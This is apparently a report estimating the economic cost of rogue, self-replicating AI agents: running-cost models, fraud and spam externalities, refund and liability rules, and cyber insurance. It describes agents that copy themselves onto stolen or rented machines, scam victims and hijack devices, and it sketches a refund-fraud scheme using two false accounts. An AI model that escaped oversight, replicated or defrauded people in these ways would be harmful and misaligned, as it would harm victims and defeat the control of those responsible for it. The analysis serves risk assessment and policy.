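An experiment on eBay comes closer to isolating the effect of trust. Paul Resnick and colleagues (2006) had an established seller offer matched sets of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new accounts with no history. Buyers paid about 8% more to the established account, so an honest newcomer would have lost about that much for being unknown. Most of that loss is a transfer to the buyer, but society loses too if the newcomer gives up selling. The experiment is old and the postcards were cheap, so the penalty could be quite different for a laptop today.

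### What the loss is worth

A software project's loss can at least be estimated from assumptions. Suppose outsiders used to send 200 changes a year, 100 of them good. Each good change saves the maintainers five hours, and reviewing any change takes one hour, so the project saves a net 300 hours a year. AI then raises the number of changes to 500 without adding any good ones. Reviewing them all takes 500 hours, which cancels out the 500 hours that the good changes save. The project is now 300 hours a year worse off than before, or $18,000 at $60 an hour, whether it keeps reviewing outside changes or stops accepting them.

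If a good change saved only three hours, the channel would have saved the project just 100 hours on net before the flood, so the project would close it and lose those 100 hours. In general, the project loses either the additional review time or the channel's former net value, whichever is smaller. This leaves out the loss of newcomers who would have become maintainers, which is probably the largest loss in the long run and the hardest to measure.

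Economists would measure the loss to readers and shoppers as lost consumer surplus, which is the most that people would have paid for something minus what they did pay. Free archives and forums have no price, so researchers ask people how much money they would want to give one up. The answers are unreliable, and they concern the loss of a whole service, while most closures remove only part of one. People also cannot say what they would have paid for a story that no magazine printed.

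Any total would also have to count review hours only once, as either a defence cost or a loss from closure, and then separate the share due to rogue agents. As far as anyone knows, people using AI tools caused all the floods described here, so that share is currently zero.

### The case for closing

Some closures may do very little harm. When curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, its maintainers worked on neglected code and took holidays. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports almost no downside. No worried company bought a support contract to keep access to the team, and only seven reports arrived in the week after reopening, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 8 August 2026. But one month is a short test, and criminals who found a flaw in July would have kept it secret.

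Easy access is also recent. GitHub points out that contributing once meant joining a mailing list and learning a project's habits, which kept out people who were not serious. Some projects are now restoring such barriers. Ghostty, a program for typing commands, is moving to contributions by invitation, and a system called Vouch requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for each newcomer. These arrangements may produce better work with less review, but they favour people who already know someone in the project.

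Chiang argues that closing a project to outsiders saves its maintainers time without making it much safer, because the worst attacks tend to come through trusted accounts. In 2024, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in the compression tool xz. The person who hid it had first spent more than two years making useful contributions to the project. Few human criminals are that patient, but an AI agent could do the same in many projects at once.

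## An annual bill for populations of different sizes

Nobody knows how many scams, break-ins or fake ad views an average instance would produce in a year, so we can't estimate the cost of a rogue population by adding them up. We can start instead from its running costs, because a population that supports itself has to earn at least that much. The totals below are calculated from stated assumptions.

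### The budget floor

An instance that costs $1 an hour to run needs $8,760 a year. The yearly cost to society is then

C = N × c × 8,760 × e

where N is the number of instances, c is the hourly running cost, and e is the externality ratio, about 5 for payment card fraud and 100 for spam.

| Instances | Income needed | Cost at ratio 5 | Cost at ratio 100 | Cost with spam income capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
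| 10,000 | $88 million | $0.4 billion | $8.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 100,000 | $876 million | $4.4 billion | $88 billion | $23 billion |
| 1 million | $8.8 billion | $44 billion | $876 billion | $63 billion |

The ratio of 100 cannot hold for a large population, because the whole spam trade took in about $200 million a year, enough to run only 23,000 instances. The last column therefore caps the agents' spam income at $200 million and assumes a ratio of 5 for the rest of their income. The cap is rough, since the $200 million figure is more than a decade old and agents might find new things to sell. Even so, $23 billion is a much more believable upper figure for 100,000 instances than $88 billion.

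### What an instance costs to run now

The $1 figure comes from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company. Running its M2.5 model continuously for an hour costs $1 at 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second and $0.30 at 50 tokens per second.

The lower price of 30 cents an hour assumes that the agent reads little. According to VentureBeat, the slower version costs $1.20 per million tokens written and $0.15 per million read. Writing at 50 tokens per second costs 22 cents an hour, which leaves 8 cents for reading about half a million tokens. But an agent usually rereads its notes at every step. With 50,000 tokens of notes and a step every 30 seconds, it would read 6 million tokens an hour, which would cost 90 cents unless the provider discounted repeated text. So $1 an hour is reasonable even for the slower version.

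A population that runs its own models has to rent or steal GPUs. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that spread across four countries in the Palisade demonstration, fits on an RTX 4090, a gaming card, if compressed to four bits per parameter. The 119-gigabyte model from the same study needs something like an H200, a data-centre chip. For those two chips, the table uses the November median prices from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). For the H100, another data-centre chip, it uses the price of completed rentals from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), because the advertised price was higher, at $3.53 an hour.

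| How one instance runs | Cost per hour | Yearly cost of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bought inference, 50 tokens per second | $0.30 | $263 million |
| Rented RTX 4090 | $0.48 | $420 million |
| Bought inference, 100 tokens per second | $1.00 | $876 million |
| Rented H100 | $2.74 | $2.4 billion |
| Rented H200 | $4.61 | $4.0 billion |

Buying inference costs less than running a model on a rented H200 because the provider shares its chips among many customers. Agents could share a chip too, as they did in the Toronto worm experiment. A population that used only the strongest models would need far more money. VentureBeat cites an estimate of $3.00 per task for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $0.15 for M2.5.

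Inference prices have been falling, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents, driven by demand for AI. A million rogue instances looking for chips would push rents up further for everyone else.

Cheaper inference lowers the minimum harm each instance must do to pay for its compute, but it could easily increase the total harm, because small scams could then support more instances.

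### Why the floor can mislead

An agent on stolen machines needs little or no income. If 100,000 instances each stole computing power worth $1 an hour and used it only to run themselves, the owners would lose $876 million a year plus the cost of cleaning up, far less than the $4.4 billion in the table. If each instance instead ran on 15 TV boxes in people's homes, which together used $130 of electricity a year, the owners would lose $13 million a year, though the agents would be slow and would need 1.5 million boxes. These figures exclude the cost of anything else the agents did.

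Some instances may earn their money honestly, as some do in the fictional *Rogue Replication Timeline*. An agent that writes useful software for a customer does little harm, apart from taking work from someone else. If half the population's income came from such work, the estimate would fall by half. But legal income is not always harmless. The blogging agent that Qu and colleagues cite earned about 10 cents for each of its 2,000 posts, which suggests that most were of little use. Qu and colleagues also mention agents that trade shares and cryptocurrency, where one trader's profit is often another's loss.

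The third problem is that an agent can take more than it needs, which pushes the estimate up. Americans reported losing $7.23 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, in 61,559 complaints (Stone, 2026, *Crypto Scam Statistics 2026*). That is about $117,000 per complaint, enough to run an instance for 13 years at $1 an hour. If 1% of 100,000 instances each took $1 million a year, they would bring in $1 billion, more than the whole population needs.

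### An estimate from above

Another way to get a total is to suppose that rogue agents add some percentage to existing online crime. The answer then depends on which measure of existing crime is right.

| Existing losses | Total | 5% more | 25% more | 100% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to the FBI, 2025 | $20.9 billion | $1.0 billion | $5.2 billion | $20.9 billion |
| American fraud, including unreported cases | $150 billion | $7.5 billion | $38 billion | $150 billion |
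| Worldwide, including defence (GovAI) | $500 billion | $25 billion | $125 billion | $500 billion |

The figure in the middle row comes from TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026). It implies that victims report only about one in every seven dollars they lose. The figure is also hard to reconcile with GovAI's estimate that individuals lose about $200 billion worldwide, since Americans would then account for three quarters of the total.

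The FBI's figure measures money taken from victims, so it is best compared with the income the agents need. If each instance needs $1 an hour, 5% of the FBI's total would support about 119,000 instances, 25% about 600,000, and 100% about 2.4 million. A population of 100,000 would add about 4% to the total if all the victims were American and all of them reported their losses. If they reported only one dollar in seven, it would add 0.6%. Reported losses rose by 26% in 2025 (Knutsson, 2026, *Cybercrime losses near $21B*), so even the 25% case would look like another year of ordinary growth.

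GovAI's figure includes defence, so it is better compared with the social costs from the budget floor. For 100,000 instances, those costs are $4.4 billion to $23 billion, or 1% to 5% of GovAI's figure. For a million, they are $44 billion to $63 billion, or 9% to 13%. The two methods therefore agree only near the bottom of the assumed increases. If social costs are five times what the instances take, a million instances would each have to take $100,000 a year to double the worldwide cost, more than 11 times what they need. That seems unlikely for a population that stays a nuisance, because losses on that scale would give banks and governments a strong reason to act.

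### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from 100,000 instances at $1 an hour and a ratio of 5, which gives $4.4 billion a year. It then changes one assumption at a time. The ranges in the last three rows are guesses.

| Assumption | Range | Yearly cost | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of instances | 10,000 to 1 million | $0.4 billion to $44 billion | 100 |
| Externality ratio | 1.1 to 27 | $1.0 billion to $23 billion | 24 |
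| Running cost per hour | $0.30 to $4.61 | $1.3 billion to $20 billion | 15 |
| Income divided by running cost | 1 to 5 | $4.4 billion to $22 billion | 5 |
| Share of income earned honestly | 50% to none | $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion | 2 |
| Share of crime that replaces human crime | 50% to none | $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion | 2 |

The ratio is 1.1 for agents that only steal computing power to run on, and it averages 27 when 100,000 instances earn all they can from spam.

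The cost depends most on the number of instances, which is also the figure with the least evidence behind it. For a population of known size, how the agents earn money matters more than anything else in the table. If they earned 90% of their income at a ratio of 5 and 10% from spam, the average ratio would be 14.5 and the cost would be $12.7 billion. Spam would cause more than two thirds of that harm.

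A population of 100,000 instances would cost about $70 million a year if every other assumption took its most favourable value, and about $120 billion if every other assumption took its least favourable value. The assumptions are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the central figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Published estimates

No published estimate gives the yearly damage from a rogue population of a stated size. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* describes a population that reaches about a million by early 2027 but does not estimate the cost of the damage.

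The closest figure is $3 billion, with a range of $2 billion to $5 billion, from *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The team, from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found 12 scenarios of lost control among 130 works that were concrete enough to price. In one, an AI system hacks other computers to run illicit copies of itself, and the copies steal "billions of dollars" from financial systems. The $3 billion is a cautious reading of that phrase, so it has no more evidence behind it than the scenario itself. It also covers a single episode and counts only the stolen money. If the social cost were five times the amount stolen, it would be $15 billion. The stolen $3 billion could run 342,000 instances for a year.

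Stix and colleagues use the same dollar figure to rate both how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to stop. This works for a catastrophe but poorly for a nuisance, which may be mild yet almost impossible to stop. They list such cases as a subject for future research.

They also count a cyberattack as a national-level event if it costs about $1.4 billion or more, a threshold adapted from an American government risk assessment. At $1 an hour and a ratio of 5, about 32,000 instances would cost that much in a year. But the threshold applies to a single event, so a population that did its damage through thousands of small thefts might never reach it.

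Other work prices individual incidents or human crime. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses 31 public events to estimate how much an authorised agent's mistakes can cost, and suggests tens of thousands of dollars for a coding agent that damages a company's systems. It gives no yearly total because it has no data on how often this happens. As a rough check, at $30,000 per incident, a bill of $4.4 billion a year would take 146,000 incidents, or about three per instance every two years, which is not absurd for agents that work around the clock.

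*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly losses from nine kinds of attack by people who use AI. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. The same method could work for rogue agents, with instances in place of attackers, and it would avoid the assumption that harm follows income. But it would first require measuring how often agents succeed against defended targets. In the one scenario assessed by both human experts and AI-simulated experts, the humans expected AI to increase losses far more, in some cases by over ten times as much. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

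### Beside other losses

Stix and colleagues use a figure of about $111 trillion a year for world output. Even a million instances would cost little by comparison.

| Yearly cost | Amount | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 instances at ratio 5 | $0.4 billion | 0.0004% |
| 100,000 instances at ratio 5 | $4.4 billion | 0.004% |
| 1 million instances at ratio 5 | $44 billion | 0.04% |
| Theft by outsiders from American shops | $40 billion | 0.04% |
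| Extra spending on cyber defence (GovAI) | $100 billion | 0.09% |
| All cybercrime (GovAI) | $500 billion | 0.45% |

The shop figure is based on a survey by the National Retail Federation, an American trade body, which estimated that shops lost $112 billion of stock in 2022 and attributed 36% of that to theft by outsiders. Shops treat such losses as a cost of doing business. They lock up razor blades and raise prices slightly, but don't expect theft to end. A million rogue instances would cost the world about as much as theft by outsiders costs American shops, and 100,000 would cost about a ninth as much.

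The comparison with defence spending is less reassuring. If news of a rogue population led organisations to spend 5% more on defence, the increase would cost $5 billion, more than the whole estimate for 100,000 instances at a ratio of 5.

### Costs without a price

Small losses of time, added up across many people, could outweigh everything in these tables. If rogue agents made each of five billion internet users spend an extra minute a week passing security checks and deleting messages, and an hour of their time were worth $5 on average, the loss would be about $22 billion a year. The spam ratio includes some of this time, but the card fraud ratio does not.

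The bill also excludes anxiety. Distress made up 42% of the estimated cost of a British robbery, but the card fraud figures don't include it. A person who loses their savings to a chatbot they trusted may suffer at least as much as someone robbed of a wallet. People who are never cheated may still worry about whether the stranger they are writing to is real.

Lost openness is probably the largest omission. The agents earn nothing when a forum closes to newcomers, so a calculation based on their income leaves out this loss. It would also leave out an accident on the scale of the NotPetya outbreak, because an agent that caused one by mistake while looking for a server to run on would gain almost nothing.

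## Who pays

The estimated cost of 100,000 instances, $4.4 billion a year, would fall first on the people and firms they cheat or hack. Much of it would then be passed on through refunds, prices and taxes to people who never dealt with a rogue agent.

### How a loss travels

Suppose an agent talks someone into transferring £10,000. Without a refund, the household bears the whole loss. If a bank refunds it, the bank can raise fees, pay less interest on savings, cut other spending or accept a lower profit. The government may also share the cost, because a bank that can deduct the refund from profits taxed at 25% pays £2,500 less tax.

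A business is more likely to pass a cost on to its customers if its rivals face it too. A shop that loses £10,000 to a break-in can't easily raise its prices if the shop next door lost nothing, so its owner pays. But every online shop needs protection against bots, so that cost ends up in prices. Customers would therefore pay for most of the defence against rogue agents, while the owners of firms hit by agents would bear more of the direct losses. When the victim is a public body, as in the USAID mining case, taxpayers usually pay.

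### Refund rules in late 2026

A bank generally has to refund a customer if a thief uses their account without their knowledge. The rules vary much more for authorised fraud, in which a scammer tricks the customer into making the payment.

| Place | Who refunds authorised fraud | Conditions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Sending and receiving banks, half each | Most domestic transfers, up to £85,000 | In force since October 2024 |
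| Singapore | Bank or phone company | Phishing only, if the firm breached a duty | In force since December 2024 |
| Australia | Bank, phone company or digital platform | The firm breached a duty, or the loss is small | Most duties start in March 2027 |
| European Union | Bank, which may reclaim the money from a platform | The scammer posed as the bank | Not yet in force |
| United States | Usually nobody | None | No general right to a refund |

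The British rule is the most generous. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) explains that the victim's bank must normally refund the victim within five business days. The bank may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were too careless, but neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability made it hard to protect themselves. The rule covers individuals, very small firms and charities. It excludes payments abroad and to cryptocurrency exchanges.

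In Singapore, phishing victims get a payout only if a bank or phone company failed in one of its set duties, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2024). After a public consultation, regulators added a duty for banks to watch for fraud, Goh and Tok report. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) puts Singapore's scam losses at S$1.1 billion in 2024 and S$840 million in the first 11 months of 2025. That is a fall of about 17% in the yearly rate, but the totals cover every kind of scam, so they are weak evidence of the phishing rule's effect.

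Australia's Scams Prevention Framework also covers digital platforms. Most duties start on 31 March 2027, according to the *Scams Prevention Framework* page of ASIC, the country's financial regulator. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) reports that firms will face penalties of up to A$50 million per breach and that victims will be able to sue them. The Australian Treasury's *Internal Dispute Resolution under the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026) proposes splitting a loss equally among all the firms that breached their duties. It also proposes automatic refunds for verified losses below A$3,000, because an investigation could cost more than the refund.

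The EU's member states adopted their position on the new payment rules by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The rules still needed a second reading in the European Parliament. They will apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to the law firm Matheson (2026), so not before September 2028. Under the agreement described in the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a customer tricked by someone posing as their bank gets a full refund after telling the bank and the police. An online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it must then compensate the bank. Victims of romance scams get no such automatic refund.

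American federal law limits what consumers lose when somebody else uses their account, but it generally gives them no right to a refund if they sent the money themselves.

### One £10,000 scam

Suppose an agent posing as an investment adviser finds a victim on a social media platform, and the victim transfers £10,000 to an account at another bank in the same country. The table shows who would pay under the British rule and under the Australian proposal, assuming the British bank deducts the full £100.

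| Who pays | UK | Australia, no breach | Australia, platform in breach | Australia, platform and both banks in breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | £100 | £10,000 | £0 | £0 |
| Sending bank | £4,950 | £0 | £0 | £3,333 |
| Receiving bank | £4,950 | £0 | £0 | £3,333 |
| Platform | £0 | £0 | £10,000 | £3,333 |

The British victim is much better protected if every firm did its job, but the platform where the scam began never pays.

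The British rule would not have applied if the victim had sent the money to a cryptocurrency exchange. This is a serious gap, because a rogue agent would most want cryptocurrency. Frontier Economics estimates that British losses through such exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, though they had been growing since well before the rule took effect.

For very small losses, the Australian proposal is more generous than the British rules. A British bank that withholds the first £100 of a claim pays nothing on a £60 scam, while an Australian victim would get the equivalent sum back without an investigation. An agent that spends five cents on a conversation can cover its costs with £60 scams, and British victims could bear much of the loss.

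### Liability for whoever can prevent the loss

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose one in 10,000 customers loses £10,000 a year to a scam. If every customer spent ten minutes a year on extra checks, and their time were worth £20 an hour, preventing that loss would cost about £33,000. If the bank could prevent it with £3,000 of monitoring, it should do so, but it has little reason to spend the money unless it has to pay for the scam. (These figures are invented.)

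Britain provides a partial test, because banks that received stolen money generally paid nothing until October 2024. Frontier Economics found that the annual value of authorised scams then fell to about 21%, or £73 million, below its 2023 level. The five payment firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut those rates by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%, and some did not cut them at all.

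We would expect this if liability made firms try harder, and several firms said in interviews that it had. But unusually high rates also tend to fall back without any change in policy. The rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

The share of lost money that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%, but their total refund bill stayed at about £228 million a year because annual losses fell from about £423 million to £350 million. That is about £4 a year for each of roughly 55 million British adults.

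Banks and other payment firms also spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But scams that send money abroad grew by £39 million over the same period. If the rule caused all of that growth, and scams that victims had not yet reported fell at the same rate as reported ones, the net result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics thinks the true benefit is higher, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule. That is plausible, but the measured benefits only roughly cover the costs.

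Banks may not always be the cheapest place to stop a scam. Some people told Frontier Economics that the rule puts too little pressure on the platforms and phone companies where many scams start. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) plans to publish data in December on which platforms fraudsters use most, and to decide in May 2027 on changes to the rule.

### Whether refunds make people careless

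If banks refund every scam, customers have less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. The PSR (2026) sees no sign of it so far. Over the first 18 months, banks rejected 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care, and in early 2026 the share was 2%.

That is weak evidence, because banks told Frontier Economics that they found carelessness hard to prove. Stronger evidence comes from a January 2025 survey, in which only 24% of consumers knew the rule existed. People can't become careless because of a refund they have never heard of, but this will be less reassuring as more of them learn about it. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in low-value purchase scams, where carelessness might show up first. But scammers were also splitting their demands into several smaller payments, which raises the count too.

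False claims are a related risk. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as confirmed customer fraud, though some suspected more than they could prove. An agent that controlled two bank accounts in false names could send £10,000 from one to the other, report a scam and collect £9,900 in reimbursement. This might not work often, because the agent would have to get both accounts past identity checks and avoid a bank's suspicion when it claimed, but copies of the agent could repeat the fraud at many banks.

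### Who loses most

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025. That was 37% of all losses reported to the FBI, though they make up about a quarter of the population. People in their 30s and 40s reported $4.6 billion, according to AARP (2026), an organisation for older Americans. The FBI reported about $4.9 billion in losses for the older group in 2024, so their losses rose by a little under 60%, close to AARP's estimate of about 60%. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts the rise at 37%, which may be the older group's share of all losses, given by mistake.

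Older people also had the highest average loss per victim, according to The National CIO Review's *FBI Cybercrime Report Reveals $20.8 Billion Lost in 2025*. They tend to have more savings, so their higher losses don't mean they are easier to fool. Those savings make them better targets for a human scammer who has to choose whom to pursue. A rogue AI that spends little on each conversation has less need to choose, so it could spread losses more evenly across ages.

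The costs could also shift towards poorer people. Dollar totals give these people little weight because they have less savings to lose. A $1,000 loss is 5% of a year's income for someone who earns $20,000 and 0.5% for someone who earns $200,000. Many people on low incomes would also have to borrow to replace the money.

Small firms have a similar problem, since they have less money to absorb a loss. Holders of business and other non-personal accounts in Britain reported £76 million of authorised fraud in 2025, and only the smallest firms qualify for the mandatory refund. At most of the payment firms that pay refunds, the yearly cost either fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but at one it rose by 2.6%. Smaller and growing payment firms may find such increases harder to absorb.

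Comparing countries is difficult because they count different things. The amounts per person below are the totals divided by approximate populations.

| Country | Reported losses | Per person | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | $20.9 billion | $61 | Internet crime reported to the FBI |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | £1.3 billion | £19 (about $25) | Payment fraud reported by the industry |
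| Singapore, 2024 | S$1.1 billion | S$183 (about US$137) | Scams |

The American figure includes crimes against companies, and many victims in every country don't report the crimes. Singapore's high losses per person suggest that a small, rich country can be an attractive target, but better reporting could explain part of the difference.

### What a refund does not repair

In a PSR survey of more than 1,500 British adults, almost one in five fraud victims said it had left them anxious or depressed, and half said they trusted other people less. About a third had lost confidence in new payment methods. FF News reports that the most common cases were purchase scams under £200, so people who lose small sums may suffer these harms too.

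In another survey cited by Frontier Economics, 85% of victims reported long-term effects. This harm depends heavily on how many people are cheated, whatever happens to their money. If agents replaced one £10,000 scam with a hundred £100 scams, the financial loss would be the same, but a hundred people would have to recover instead of one.

### An offender that is not a person

A rogue agent leaves nobody to arrest or deter, and usually little money to recover. Its wallet may hold only a few weeks of running costs, and the police can't empty it without the keys. The agent may already have paid the rest to a hosting company, and English and American law usually let a company keep money it accepted in good faith in return for a service. The best chance of recovering money is to stop the payment before it reaches the agent.

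The refund rules would still work, because none of them requires finding the offender. Britain produces roughly 3% of world output. If it bore the same share of the $876 million a year that 100,000 instances need, its victims would lose about £20 million a year, and banks would repay £13 million of that at the current refund rate. Banks would repay much less if the agents took only cryptocurrency. Whoever was left with the loss would then look for someone else to hold responsible.

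The model's developer is an obvious target for lawsuits because it is often rich and easy to find. It could have kept the model private, but it cannot recall the model once the weights are public, and someone else may have removed the safeguards. The person suing would also have to show which model the agent was running. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It would be little help to a scam victim, though, because it does not cover purely financial losses. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

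A hosting company can more easily stop an agent because it can switch off the server, but it usually doesn't know what its customers' programs are doing. One compromise, based on the EU's rule for platforms, would make a host liable only if someone reported the agent and the host failed to act. Hosts would then have a reason to respond quickly to reports and wouldn't have to inspect every customer, although the agent might already have copied itself elsewhere.

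Making device owners pay would be hard to justify. If an agent running on 15 hijacked TV boxes stole £10,000, an equal split would cost each owner £667, far more than the $55 box is worth. The owners are victims too, and most would not know anything was wrong. The manufacturer could fix a flaw in every box with one update, so it is a better candidate to cover the loss, if it still exists and a court can make it pay.

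The strongest claim would be against a person who launched the agent and still receives part of its surplus, as in the mixed arrangement that Qu and colleagues describe. A court could seize that person's share.

Under the Australian Treasury's proposal, a firm that breached its duties could not reduce its share by blaming a company outside the framework, because the victim would then bear the difference. This would spare victims a long dispute about who was responsible for the agent. But banks, phone companies and platforms would pay the whole bill unless they recovered some of it from a developer or host in a separate case.

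## Whether insurance can carry the losses

A victim who cannot recover money from a developer or a hosting company may still have insurance. Insurance replaces an uncertain and possibly ruinous loss with a fixed premium. It works only if the insurer can roughly predict its customers' total losses.

### What makes a risk insurable

Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, judged cyber risk against nine conditions that the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. The table combines the two conditions about law and public policy and adds a last column on what a steady rogue population would probably change.

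| Condition | Verdict in 2015 | Effect of a steady rogue population |
|---|---|---|
| Losses are independent, with known odds | Problematic | More data, but copies may exploit the same flaws |
| The largest possible loss is manageable | Not problematic | Worse if many copies use one flaw at once |
| The average loss is moderate | Not problematic | Probably little change |
| Losses are frequent enough to pool | Not problematic | Easier to meet |
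| Customers cannot hide their risk or become careless | Problematic | Little change |
| Premiums are affordable | Less and less problematic | Higher premiums |
| Limits on payouts are acceptable | Problematic | Possibly lower limits |
| Law and public policy allow the cover | Less problematic | New disputes over AI |

Biener and colleagues found 994 cyber incidents among 22,075 publicly reported business losses from 1971 to 2009. Only 16.8% involved a related loss at another firm, and a policy paying up to $50 million would have fully covered 92% of the incidents. But the data end eight years before WannaCry and NotPetya, and the largest loss they counted as cyber, $13.3 billion at the Bank of China, was a money-laundering case in which employees manipulated the bank's controls. Their conclusion that the largest possible loss is manageable therefore needs the most caution today.

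### Everyday losses and shared flaws

Take an insurer with 10,000 policies, where each customer has a 2% chance a year of losing $100,000. It should expect 200 claims, or $20 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much the total varies from year to year, is

$100,000 × √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = $1.4 million

In about 95% of years, claims would total between $17 million and $23 million. The size of the loss is realistic for small firms, whose average claim at Chubb, a large insurer, was about $142,000 in 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2026).

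If a rogue population doubled the chance of a loss to 4%, expected claims would rise to $40 million, but the standard deviation would rise only to about $2 million. The insurer would have to double its premiums, but its claims would be more predictable relative to their size. Steady harm from an endemic population is therefore insurable in principle.

Small, predictable losses may not be worth insuring. American cyber insurers spent about 53 cents of each premium dollar on claims and related legal costs in 2025. At that rate, a firm that reliably lost $5,000 a year to small incidents would pay about $9,400 a year to insure against them. It would do better to choose a policy with a deductible, bear the small losses itself, and insure only against larger ones.

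The calculation changes if losses tend to strike together. If ρ is the correlation between any two customers' losses, the standard deviation becomes

$100,000 × √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 × (1 + 9,999ρ))

A correlation of 0.01 between policyholders' claims raises the standard deviation of total claims tenfold, to $14 million. Selling more policies would hardly help, because the standard deviation could never fall below 70% of expected claims.

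Insurers call the extreme version accumulation risk. A shared flaw that hit 30% of the policies would cost $300 million, or 15 years of expected claims. If this happened once in 50 years, it would add only $6 million a year on average, or $600 per policy. But the insurer would need access to $300 million every year. If investors wanted 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the charge would be another $1,500 per policy, compared with $2,000 for the everyday losses. (The 5% and the 50 years are invented.)

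A rogue population could cause both scattered losses and simultaneous ones. The Toronto worm worked out a separate approach for each machine, which would spread break-ins over time. But copies of one model have the same skills and could tell each other about a new flaw. A flaw as widespread as those in PHP in October would expose many policyholders at once, whoever exploited it.

Insurers pass much of this risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, reports that reinsurers took on 50% to 75% of cyber premiums between 2022 and 2024. Five reinsurers accounted for 62% of cyber premiums in 2025. Cyber risk is harder to spread among reinsurers than the risk of house fires, because three cloud providers hold over 60%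 of the world cloud market and a failure at one could affect customers of every insurer.

Reinsurers can in turn sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. According to S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, investors mainly want to cover rare, extreme events and avoid frequent small losses, which are the kind an endemic population would cause. Even for extreme events, the market for cyber bonds is small. By mid-July, the only new cyber deal of 2026 was a $35 million bond covering cloud outages, which would pay for about an eighth of the $300 million event.

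### The market in 2026

Cyber insurance is a small business with rising losses and falling prices. Worldwide premiums passed $16 billion in 2025, according to an estimate in Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). More than half of that came from the United States. According to figures from American state regulators, summarised in Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026), premiums rose 3.5% to $9.46 billion, claims rose 20% to 56,323, and the loss ratio rose from 48.7% to 53%.

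Some of the growth was not new business. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) attributes most of the rise in premiums at insurers based in the United States to one company that moved business there from abroad. The number of policies rose by a third, but mostly through small additions to other business insurance. These make up 62.8% of policies but only 3.9% of premiums, or roughly $80 a year per policy.

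The rating agency AM Best warned that insurers would struggle to lower the loss ratio while prices kept falling, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Prices may now have stopped falling. *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that S&P thinks American prices could rise in the second half of 2027. S&P considers a gradual recovery in prices more likely than years of losses followed by a sharp correction like the one after the ransomware surge of 2021.

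The attacks of autumn 2026 tested insurers in Japan. Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of cyber claims in October, and claims at Sompo ran at 2.5 times their average, according to *AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (Sano, 2026). Sompo also reported that inquiries about more cover had tripled. Tokio Marine still expected its losses to stay within its plan for the year. This suggests that insurers can absorb a sudden rise in ordinary break-ins, but one month of claims gives little idea of their final cost, and only 8.8% of small-business owners in Japan reported having cyber cover in a 2025 survey.

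As well as money, many policies promise specialists who investigate a break-in and restore systems. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) describes firms that had run out of these staff. An insurer with enough money to pay 3,000 claims at once may still be unable to find 3,000 teams of investigators.

### How much insurance already pays

Currat and colleagues cite an estimate by the reinsurer Swiss Re that only 60% to 70% of large companies in North America and Europe buy cyber insurance, along with 10% to 20% of small and medium-sized ones. They also cite a widely quoted figure that insurance covers about 1% of the world's cyber losses. That share depends on estimates of total losses, which range from $1 trillion to over $10 trillion, and the upper end has little basis.

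Insurers cover a somewhat higher share of losses under GovAI's estimates. If insurers everywhere pay out 53% of premiums, they pay about $8.5 billion a year. That is 1.7% of GovAI's $500 billion total, or about 4% of the $200 billion that attacks and their aftermath cost businesses.

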